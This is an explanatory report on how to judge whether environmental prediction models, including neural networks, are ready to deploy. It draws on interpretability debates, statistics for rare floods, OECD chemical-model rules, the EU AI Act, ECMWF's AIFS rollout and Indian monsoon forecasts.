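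Breiman had claimed the opposite, that accuracy and simplicity conflict. In his comparison, replacing a single decision tree with a random forest cut the error from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer data, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes data. Rudin would object that Breiman's single trees came from a method published in 1984, and that newer methods find better small models. The gap in accuracy evidently varies between problems, so a developer should measure it.

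One of Rudin's proposals would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are. A stricter proposal would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. Even the stricter rule would allow an opaque model that is more accurate than any readable one, so it would not require every model to be understood.

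Her environmental example comes from the California wildfires of 2018. Google was showing air-quality estimates from a company called BreezoMeter, whose model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when several other models rated it as dangerously bad and people were finding ash on their cars. The model was proprietary, so outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong. But they could have detected the error without access to the model, by comparing its estimates with the US Environmental Protection Agency's free air-quality index.

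In hydrology, James Kirchner argued in 2006 that models should get the right answers for the right reasons. *Simple models for complex hydrologic behavior* (Kirchner, 2008) adds that solving practical water problems will require better scientific understanding. His concern applies to traditional models too, many of which reproduce a river's flow after calibration but not the snow cover, groundwater or soil moisture in its catchment. This failure matters a great deal when someone uses the model to decide how much groundwater farmers can pump, though it may not matter to someone who needs only tomorrow's flow.

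The philosopher Emily Sullivan took a position between these camps in 2022. She was asking whether scientists can learn about the world from an opaque model, not when to deploy one. She argued that the obstacle is a lack of evidence linking the model to the world, rather than opacity itself. An opaque network that identifies trees from pictures of their crowns has some of this evidence, because botanists know independently that species differ in crown shape and leaf colour. A regression that predicts beetle infestation from a photograph's brightness has none, even if it is easy to interpret.

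### The argument from untested conditions

The best argument for requiring understanding combines Cox's point with the one Oldham-Dorrington and colleagues make about the climate:

1. Tests cover only conditions that someone has observed.
2. People will use the model in conditions beyond those.
3. Only knowledge of the mechanism can support a prediction there.
4. Therefore, passing tests is not enough, and deployment also requires knowledge of the mechanism.

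Tests that need a measured outcome can cover only observed conditions, but developers can imitate new conditions by withholding the largest floods or strongest storms from training. They can also run probes like HydroTuring's, although these already draw on knowledge of the mechanism, because someone has to know the right response.

How often use goes beyond the observed conditions can be worked out in a simple case. Suppose a river has 30 years of records, its climate is stable and its yearly floods are independent. Over the next ten years there will be 40 years in all, and each is equally likely to contain the largest flood. The chance that the old record falls is therefore

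within 10 years: 10 / (30 + 10) = 25%

within 70 years: 70 / (30 + 70) = 70%

The argument for mechanistic understanding applies to a dam that will stand for 70 years, because it will probably face a flood larger than any in the data, even without climate change. The argument is weak for a model that counts animals in this year's camera-trap pictures, because the model may never encounter unfamiliar conditions as long as the cameras stay where they are.

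A model's record of extrapolating can support a prediction in new conditions, so the weakest step in the argument is the claim that only knowledge of the mechanism can do so. If a network trained on small floods has predicted larger ones well in hundreds of catchments, that is a reason to expect it to predict floods somewhat larger still. This inference assumes that the next increase in flood size will resemble earlier ones, which is false if the river is about to overflow its banks for the first time. Every prediction about new conditions assumes that something will stay the same, and knowledge of the process is usually the best basis for that assumption.

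The argument also concerns knowledge of the river, so it does not show that anyone needs to know what each part of a neural network computes. Someone who had traced every calculation in the network but knew no hydrology could not tell whether its response to heavier rain was right.

### Process-based models have fitted parameters

If knowledge of the mechanism is the standard, process-based models have to meet it as well. Take a common equation for snowmelt:

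melt per day = k × (air temperature in degrees above zero)

The equation's form makes physical sense, but hydrologists often choose k to match past flow. Suppose k is 4 mm per degree in a shady forest. On a day at 5 °C, the model predicts 20 mm of melt. A fire then destroys the canopy, more sunlight reaches the snow and the true value of k rises to 6. The melt at 5 °C is now 30 mm, but the model still predicts 20. The form of the equation is still reasonable, but k was chosen to match flow from before the fire.

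Knowing the mechanism still helps here. A hydrologist who knows that k depends partly on shade can expect faster melt after the fire and measure it. A network that had learned the same relation from temperature and flow would make a similar error, but it would be less obvious what to check.

Process-based models also represent some systems much better than others. Nelson and colleagues say that these models are in theory less prone to spurious predictions, but often do poorly where biology dominates. They expect a lake's water level to be easier to simulate than the amount of algae in it. In HydroTuring's tests, AI-based and process-based models passed similar shares of the probes they were scored on. A fair rule would therefore require the same evidence from both kinds of model, instead of assuming that physical equations supply it.

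### Thirty record floods without a failure

Rare events limit what testing can show even when the model never fails. Suppose a flood model has faced 30 record floods and predicted all of them acceptably, by a definition of failure that the testers fixed beforehand. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

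(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

A model that fails on nearly one in ten record floods would therefore have a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 30. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at about 3/n after n successes and no failures. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. The model would need about 300 record floods without a failure to bring the bound down to 1%. A single failure in the 30 would raise the bound to about 15%.

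The calculation assumes that the floods are independent and that the model has the same chance of failing in each. Floods on neighbouring rivers often come from the same storm. If the 30 floods came from only three storms, and the model always succeeded or failed on a whole storm at once, the evidence would amount to three trials:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63%

The bound also applies only to floods like the ones tested. It does not cover a flood twice as large as any of them.

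Understanding how floods form can help show which other cases count as evidence about record floods, and this doesn't require knowing how the model works internally. If hydrologists have good reason to think that 270 moderate floods formed in the same way as the 30 record ones, and the model predicted those too, they can pool all 300 and the bound drops to about 1%. Pooling is a mistake if only the record floods spill over the banks, because water behaves differently on a floodplain than in a channel.

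A model whose failure rate could be as high as 10% may still be worth deploying, because the alternative may be worse. Suppose the old forecasting method failed in six of the same 30 floods and the new model failed in none. If the two were equally good, the chance that all six failures would be the old method's is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. Thirty independent floods can therefore be good evidence that the new model is better, even though they can't show that it hardly ever fails.

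### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Several writers on medical AI answer the demand for mechanistic understanding by pointing to drugs that doctors prescribed without it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. Withholding these drugs until someone had explained how they worked would have harmed patients.

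Plausible mechanisms have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because these participants had more lung cancer and more deaths than the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually have a theory of how they should work.

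The analogy is good evidence that careful testing can justify using something whose mechanism is unknown, but it also shows how much testing that takes. Researchers in a randomised trial assign the drug by chance, so the two groups differ only by luck and the treatment. They then follow the patients and count outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths. After approval, regulators keep collecting reports of side effects. The approval covers particular uses and doses, since a trial of one aspirin tablet doesn't show that taking fifty is safe.

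Many environmental models have only been compared with past records. Daily weather forecasts come closest to the medical standard for surveillance, since meteorologists can score every forecast within days. A map of forest biomass may not be checked against new measurements for years, and a projection for 2070 cannot be scored before then. Researchers cannot run a randomised trial on the planet's climate, but an agency could randomly choose which districts receive warnings from a new flood model first, then compare the damage. Writers who use the drug analogy generally want opaque models restricted to the tasks on which they have been tested, compared with current practice in trials and audited after deployment. An environmental agency that relies on the analogy should accept those conditions too.

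### When understanding would change the decision

Finding out how a model works takes time, and it helps a decision only if some possible finding would lead to a different choice. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 70% chance that its new flood model is sound and a 30% chance that the model has a hidden cap on extreme flows. In an extreme flood, the expected damage is £10 million with a sound model, £100 million with a capped one and £30 million with the old method:

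use the new model: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = £37 million

use the old method: £30 million

find out first, then choose: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = £16 million

Without more information, the agency should keep the old method. Learning whether the cap exists would save £14 million on average in such a flood. Suppose that in ordinary floods the new model leads to £10 million of damage, with or without the cap, and the old method leads to £30 million. The agency should then use the new model, and learning about the cap would save nothing. The agency could also look for the cap by running the model on ever larger storms, which would probably be cheaper than studying the network's internal activity.

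The same reasoning can be applied to other uses:

| Use of the model | What would help most |
|---|---|
| Forecasting tomorrow's flow on a river with a gauge | Scoring each forecast the next day |
| Mapping biomass in highlands that nobody has sampled | Measuring randomly chosen highland plots |
| Designing a dam for a flood larger than any on record | Knowledge of how such floods form, and checks that the model's responses agree with it |
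| Predicting what thinning a forest would do to its fire risk | An experiment, or causal knowledge of fire |
| Choosing between two models with equal scores but different predictions | Finding out which inputs each model relies on, or collecting data where they disagree |

Thinning a forest is like Cox's example of reducing medical X-rays, because in both cases people want to know what an action would cause. If managers have mostly thinned the forests that were most likely to burn, past data may show more fires in thinned forests even if thinning prevents fires. More data of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of this misleading association.

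If an agency plans to use a biomass map in a warmer climate, attribution could help it choose between a model that relies on elevation and one that relies on temperature, although attribution has limits when inputs are correlated. If the map is only for this year, the agency would learn more by sending a field team to places where the two models' maps differ.

Understanding a model can also let people correct it during use. Lee and colleagues describe networks that estimate concepts chosen by experts and then base their predictions on those estimates. In one study of knee arthritis, predictions from X-rays improved significantly when experts corrected the estimates. These networks need concepts defined by experts for the task, which don't transfer easily to other tasks. But the approach would suit a river model that estimates mountain snow and uses that estimate to predict the spring flood,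 because a forecaster with a fresh snow survey could replace a wrong estimate before issuing the forecast.

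## How do regulators and forecasting services decide that a model is ready?

Chemical regulators have used predictive models for decades because nobody has tested most chemicals for every kind of harm. Companies and agencies often estimate a chemical's toxicity from its structure, using models called quantitative structure–activity relationships (QSARs). In 2004 the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on what a regulator should know about such a model. Its rules are a useful precedent for environmental models, since a regulator who relies on a QSAR for an untested chemical is in much the same position as a land manager who relies on a map for an unmeasured valley.

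### Five principles for chemical models

The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) call for five kinds of information:

- a defined endpoint, meaning exactly which outcome the model predicts, since laboratories can measure the same kind of harm with different protocols;
- an unambiguous algorithm, so that other people can check the model's performance;
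- a defined domain of applicability, meaning the chemicals for which the model can make reliable predictions;
- measures of how well the model fits its training data, how stable it is and how well it predicts new chemicals;
- "a mechanistic interpretation, if possible".

A model might predict how toxic a chemical is to fish from how readily it dissolves in fat. A plausible mechanism is that fat-soluble chemicals build up in the fish's cell membranes and disturb them. A chemical that also reacts with proteins can be far more toxic than this mechanism implies, so the model's domain should exclude it, even if its solubility is well within the range of the training data.

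The OECD's notes describe the domain in terms of chemical structures, physical properties and mechanisms of action, so it is broader than Meyer and Pebesma's area of applicability, which depends only on the model's inputs. This description also brings some knowledge of mechanisms into the third principle, which is not qualified by "if possible".

The fifth principle is conditional because scientists can't always find a mechanism for a model, and sometimes several fit the same model. The notes add that a model with no apparent mechanism may still be useful to regulators, who need not reject it if it predicts well. Developers should still consider whether the inputs could plausibly be connected to the outcome, and document what they find.

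### Checking each prediction

Experience with QSARs showed that even a valid model can make predictions that a regulator should not accept. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds four conditions for each prediction. The input must be correct, the chemical must be within the model's domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the result must answer the regulator's question.

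An assessor works through a checklist and rates the uncertainty of each item as low, medium or high. Undocumented items count as high uncertainty unless there is a good justification. An acceptable prediction should normally meet all the most important items with low or medium uncertainty. If the chemical is clearly outside the model's domain, the assessor should usually stop, but may continue if, for instance, a laboratory test is technically impossible.

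To judge reliability, the assessor looks at how accurate the model is for similar chemicals, preferably ones that were not in its training data. The assessor also considers known mechanisms. Suppose a model predicts that a chemical does not cause skin allergies, but chemists know that it binds to proteins, which is one way such allergies start. The applicant then has to justify the prediction. A regulator can therefore accept a model whose mechanism is unknown but reject one of its predictions because it conflicts with a known mechanism.

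Whether a prediction is good enough depends on the decision it will be used for. If a rule applies to chemicals with a solubility below 0.10 mg per litre, a highly uncertain prediction of 0.09 mg per litre is not enough to determine whether the rule applies. The same uncertainty might not matter if the prediction were 50 mg per litre.

Some regulators require more than one model. An international guideline on DNA-damaging impurities in medicines calls for one model based on expert rules and another on statistics. Agreement between two models is better evidence when they have different training data, methods or inputs.

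The framework sets no minimum accuracy, partly because scientists have not agreed on one and partly because the right level depends on the use. It also reports no scientific consensus on how to measure accuracy for new chemicals, although the OECD had recommended further work on this in 2004. Environmental mapmakers also still disagree about cross-validation. The second edition, the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2024), added a standard format for reporting results that combine several predictions.

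### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act applies to AI in many fields, but its strictest duties for permitted uses cover only systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe any features that help explain the output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness.

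The phrase "where applicable" works much like the OECD's "if possible". A provider must disclose what can be explained, but neither article requires anyone to know how a neural network computes its predictions. The duty to state the circumstances that affect accuracy is also weaker than a duty to define a domain and check whether each case is inside it.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, part of the Act's explanatory text, describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety. One example is a system that monitors water pressure.

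An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed the definition of a safety component. The provider must intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only to improve performance, efficiency or convenience do not count. For environmental models, the likely results are:

| Use of the model | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Detecting dangerous pressure changes in a public water supply | High-risk |
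| Scheduling a waterworks' pumps to save electricity | Not high-risk |
| Deciding which wildfires crews should attend first | Probably high-risk, under a separate entry on emergency services |
| Forecasting floods for the general public | Not listed as such |
| Mapping forest biomass or identifying animals | Not listed |

The European Commission has published only draft guidelines on these classifications. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the infrastructure category "a narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once. A flood model might count as high-risk if a water company uses it to protect its treatment works, but might not if it runs on a public website. The high-risk rules probably would not cover a forest map, even if it misdirected millions of euros of planting.

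The duties also haven't started yet. The amendment postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the new Article 113 sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review confirms that the December 2027 date, originally 2 August 2026, applies to critical infrastructure.

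### American guidance on environmental models

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) addresses environmental models more directly in its *Guidance Document on the Development, Evaluation, and Application of Environmental Models* (2009), whose recommendations are not binding. The guidance covers every stage from a model's development to its use in decisions. The council that wrote it no longer exists, but the EPA still publishes it on its website.

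Under this guidance, peer reviewers should examine a model's "application niche", the conditions in which its use is scientifically defensible. The EPA's *Training Module on the Application of Best Modeling Practices* says that stating the niche helps decision-makers understand the model's limits. The module also covers post-audits, in which an agency compares the model's predictions with what happened after a decision.

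The amount of checking should depend on what is at stake. The EPA's *Model Evaluation* page reports an expert panel's advice to plan evaluation over a model's whole life, taking into account its complexity, the precedent it might set and the effects of the resulting decision. A model used to choose sampling sites needs less scrutiny than one used to set a pollution limit for a whole country.

### How ECMWF introduced an AI model

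ECMWF, the European weather centre, introduced its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) in stages. *AIFS* (2024) describes how the centre first built an experimental system with everything needed for daily use, including reproducible training and the centre's existing verification tools for operational forecasts. The centre tested an experimental version for 18 months before adopting the system, according to a Financial Times report, *Weather forecasting takes big step forward with Europe’s new AI system* (2025). A review published by ECMWF noted marked improvement since summer 2023 and better results than HRES, the centre's physics-based forecast, for some surface conditions.

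The developers also reduced a mismatch between the data used in training and the data used in real forecasts. According to the ECMWF newsletter, they trained AIFS on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022, but ERA5 arrives several days too late to start a real forecast. They therefore trained the model further on the analyses used to start the physics-based forecasts.

Another change added layers that keep the model's outputs within physical limits, for example by ruling out negative rainfall. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that these constraints substantially improved rain forecasts. In the river tests by Frame and colleagues, forcing a network to conserve water lowered its accuracy, but ruling out negative rainfall cannot conflict with gauge measurements, which are never negative.

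AIFS became operational on 25 February 2025 and runs alongside the physics-based system. ECMWF (2025) announced that AIFS did better than that system on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, with gains of up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The 20% is the largest gain, so it is a poor guide to the typical one. According to slides from an ECMWF workshop, AIFS missed the magnitude of some types of extreme weather, and the evaluation team was still looking for "strange behaviours".

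ECMWF did not need AIFS to be better than the physics-based system at everything, because forecasters could still consult that system where AIFS was weak. But both systems rely on the same physics-based estimate of the starting conditions, so a fault in that estimate could spoil both forecasts.

Before the later ensemble version of AIFS became fully operational on 1 July 2025, ECMWF released trial data with a list of known problems. Users could try the data and send feedback during this period, according to *ECMWF AIFS Ensemble v1 Release and More* (2025), a notice from the forecast vendor WeatherBELL. A power company, for instance, could check how accurate the wind forecasts were at its own turbines, which a global score would not show.

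### When a forecast is good enough to act on

A forecast can be more accurate than its predecessor and still lead someone to the wrong decision. The cost-loss rule connects accuracy with decisions. Suppose that protecting something costs C, and that without protection a bad event would cause an avoidable loss of L. If the event has probability p, going without protection costs pL on average. Protection is therefore worthwhile when

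pL > C, or p > C/L

If protecting against an event costs 10 and the event causes a loss of 100 without protection, people should act when its probability is above 10%. If the true probability is 12% but the forecast is 8%, they will not act, and will lose 12 on average instead of 10. Over 100 such occasions, the mistake costs about 200.

For the same people, a forecast of 30% when the true risk is 34% does no harm, because they would act either way. An error matters when it puts the forecast on the wrong side of someone's threshold, as with the uncertain solubility of 0.09. A service with one client can therefore concentrate on being accurate near that client's threshold, but one with millions of users has to be well calibrated at every probability because their thresholds differ.

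The rule assumes that people care only about their average costs. A family that could lose its farm in one bad season may reasonably pay for protection even when the probability of such a season is much lower than C/L.

### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

Indian farmers who plant at the first rains can lose their crop if a long dry spell follows. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent weekly text messages to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, giving the probability that the monsoon would start locally in each of the next four weeks. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, describe how they chose the AI models behind these forecasts.

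They first defined an outcome that matters to farmers, the local start of the monsoon. It begins with the first five-day wet spell typical of the rainy season there, provided no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days. For the benchmark, they replaced the dry-spell condition with one based on the usual date of the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, in southern India, because checking for dry spells would have required forecasts extending another 30 days.

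The team tested six AI models and ECMWF's physics-based model against Indian rain gauges. They started forecasts twice a week from May each year, as a real service would, instead of a few days before a known monsoon onset, so false alarms were possible. Each place has only one onset a year, so 2019–2024 provided only six per place that were not in most of the models' training data. The team therefore also ran the openly available models on 1965–1978, although the lack of satellite data makes the starting conditions for those years less accurate.

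Across central India, most models' errors were about two days smaller than those of the historical average date for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Beyond that, most did about as well as the average date or worse. No model was consistently best, and the raw probabilities were generally too high. The team excluded four AI models, mostly for practical reasons:

| Model | Main reason for excluding it |
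|---|---|
| FuXi-S2S | Nobody outside its developers could run it in real time |
| GraphCast | Too little skill several weeks ahead |
| FuXi | In some years it predicted no onset at all |
| GenCast | Too slow to test on many past years |

GenCast was among the most accurate models in the years the team tested. Excluding it was still defensible, because six or even 20 seasons is a small sample, and a model that takes little computing power to rerun can be tested on many more. The remaining models were AIFS and NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physical equations with neural networks. The team also limited the forecast area, leaving out places where dry spells often follow the first rains or where onset dates vary widely over short distances.

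The historical average is too easy a standard, however. A farmer who has seen no steady rain by late June knows that the monsoon has not started yet. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, built this knowledge into their baseline. In one region, the historical record gives a 9% chance of onset in the week after 26 June. If the monsoon has not started by then, the chance is

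P(next week | not started yet) = P(next week) / P(not started yet) ≈ 0.09 / 0.21 ≈ 42%

These two probabilities imply that 21% of onsets occur after 26 June. The team decided that farmers should receive a forecast only if it did better than this updated baseline, because some farmers would take a weaker forecast at face value and could end up worse informed than before. On their own, the AI models failed this test for forecasts more than a week ahead.

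The team then combined the AI rain forecasts with the baseline in a statistical model. This model gives a predicted wet spell more weight on dates when the real onset is likely, and gives the AI forecasts less weight for later weeks. In cross-validation on 2000–2024, the combined forecast's Brier score was about 15% better than the updated baseline's at one week ahead and somewhat better up to four weeks ahead. On 1965–1978, the gains were smaller and extended to three weeks ahead. The probabilities were well calibrated in both periods.

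These figures may somewhat overstate the models' skill. Both AI models had trained on many of the years after 2000, and the team used results from both periods to choose the models. The 2025 season was a cleaner test because the team archived the forecasts before the rains came. In that unusual year, the monsoon reached mainland India eight days early, on 24 May, then stopped advancing for more than two weeks. The combined forecasts predicted the pause and had a Brier score about 20% better than the historical record's. They also did better than the updated baseline. But neighbouring areas shared the same pause, so the correct forecasts for them are closer to one success than to dozens of independent ones.

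Sending the forecasts exposed problems that the accuracy tests had not covered. In seven of the 28 map cells that received messages, the monsoon had started, by the agricultural definition, before the first message went out. In five others, a forecast went out one to three days after the onset. The service kept sending forecasts until the weather agency, which uses a different definition of onset, declared that the monsoon had reached at least half of a cell. Aitken and colleagues left these late forecasts out of the 2025 scores, which is reasonable for judging the model, but a farmer who received one would count it as a failure of the service.

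The scores also measure only how accurate forecasts are, not whether they benefit farmers. Aitken and colleagues argue that the best sign of benefit is whether farmers who understand a forecast change their decisions. Yields in a single season can be misleading, because a farmer who buys drought-tolerant seed may sensibly accept a smaller harvest in return for less risk. The team chose to focus on monsoon onset because earlier randomised experiments found that forecasts of it change farmers' decisions.

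### Trial runs, fallbacks and monitoring

A developer can run a new model beside the existing system before anyone relies on it. Both receive the same live data, but people act only on the existing system's output, and the developer records the new model's output for comparison. The comparison covers late data, broken sensors and other faults that a tidy historical dataset may not contain.

Scoring the trial with the cost-loss rule shows which users would benefit. Suppose that ten floods occur during an invented trial, each with an avoidable loss of 100. The costs include protection after every warning and the losses from floods without a warning:

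| System | Warnings | Floods missed | Total if protection costs 10 | Total if protection costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 | 3 | 500 | 900 |
| New | 30 | 1 | 400 | 1,000 |

The new system is better for people whose protection is cheap and worse for people whose protection is expensive. Its advantage for the first group also depends on only two floods. A trial with so few floods can reveal practical faults, but evidence of accuracy has to come mainly from tests on past floods that were not in the model's training data.

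The operator also needs to decide in advance when to stop using the model. Reasonable triggers include missing inputs, a location outside the area of applicability, and recent errors above a fixed limit. Staff then need a fallback with its own evidence of accuracy, and should practise switching to it. The Indian system relied less on AI the further ahead it forecast, but this gradual change doesn't protect against a sudden fault in the data.

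Testing in effect continues indefinitely after launch. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the centre continually checks its operational forecasts, publishes the scores and presents an annual evaluation to representatives of its member states. The ECMWF newsletter also compares temperature forecasts from the AI and physics-based ensembles for August 2025 to February 2026.

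Even frequent checks can take a long time to reveal a harmful error. Suppose a model forecasts 8% whenever the true risk is 12%, as in the cost-loss example. If the forecasts were right, 100 of them would lead to about eight events, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 2.7

Twelve events would be 1.5 standard deviations above the expected number, which could easily be chance. After 500 such forecasts, 60 events where 40 were expected would be 3.3 standard deviations too many, which is strong evidence of a fault if the events are independent. Daily forecasts for hundreds of separate rivers might supply that many cases within weeks, but a forecast of monsoon onset gets one outcome per place each year. While waiting for such rare outcomes, an operator can watch for unfamiliar inputs and run each new version of the model on past seasons before it replaces the old one.
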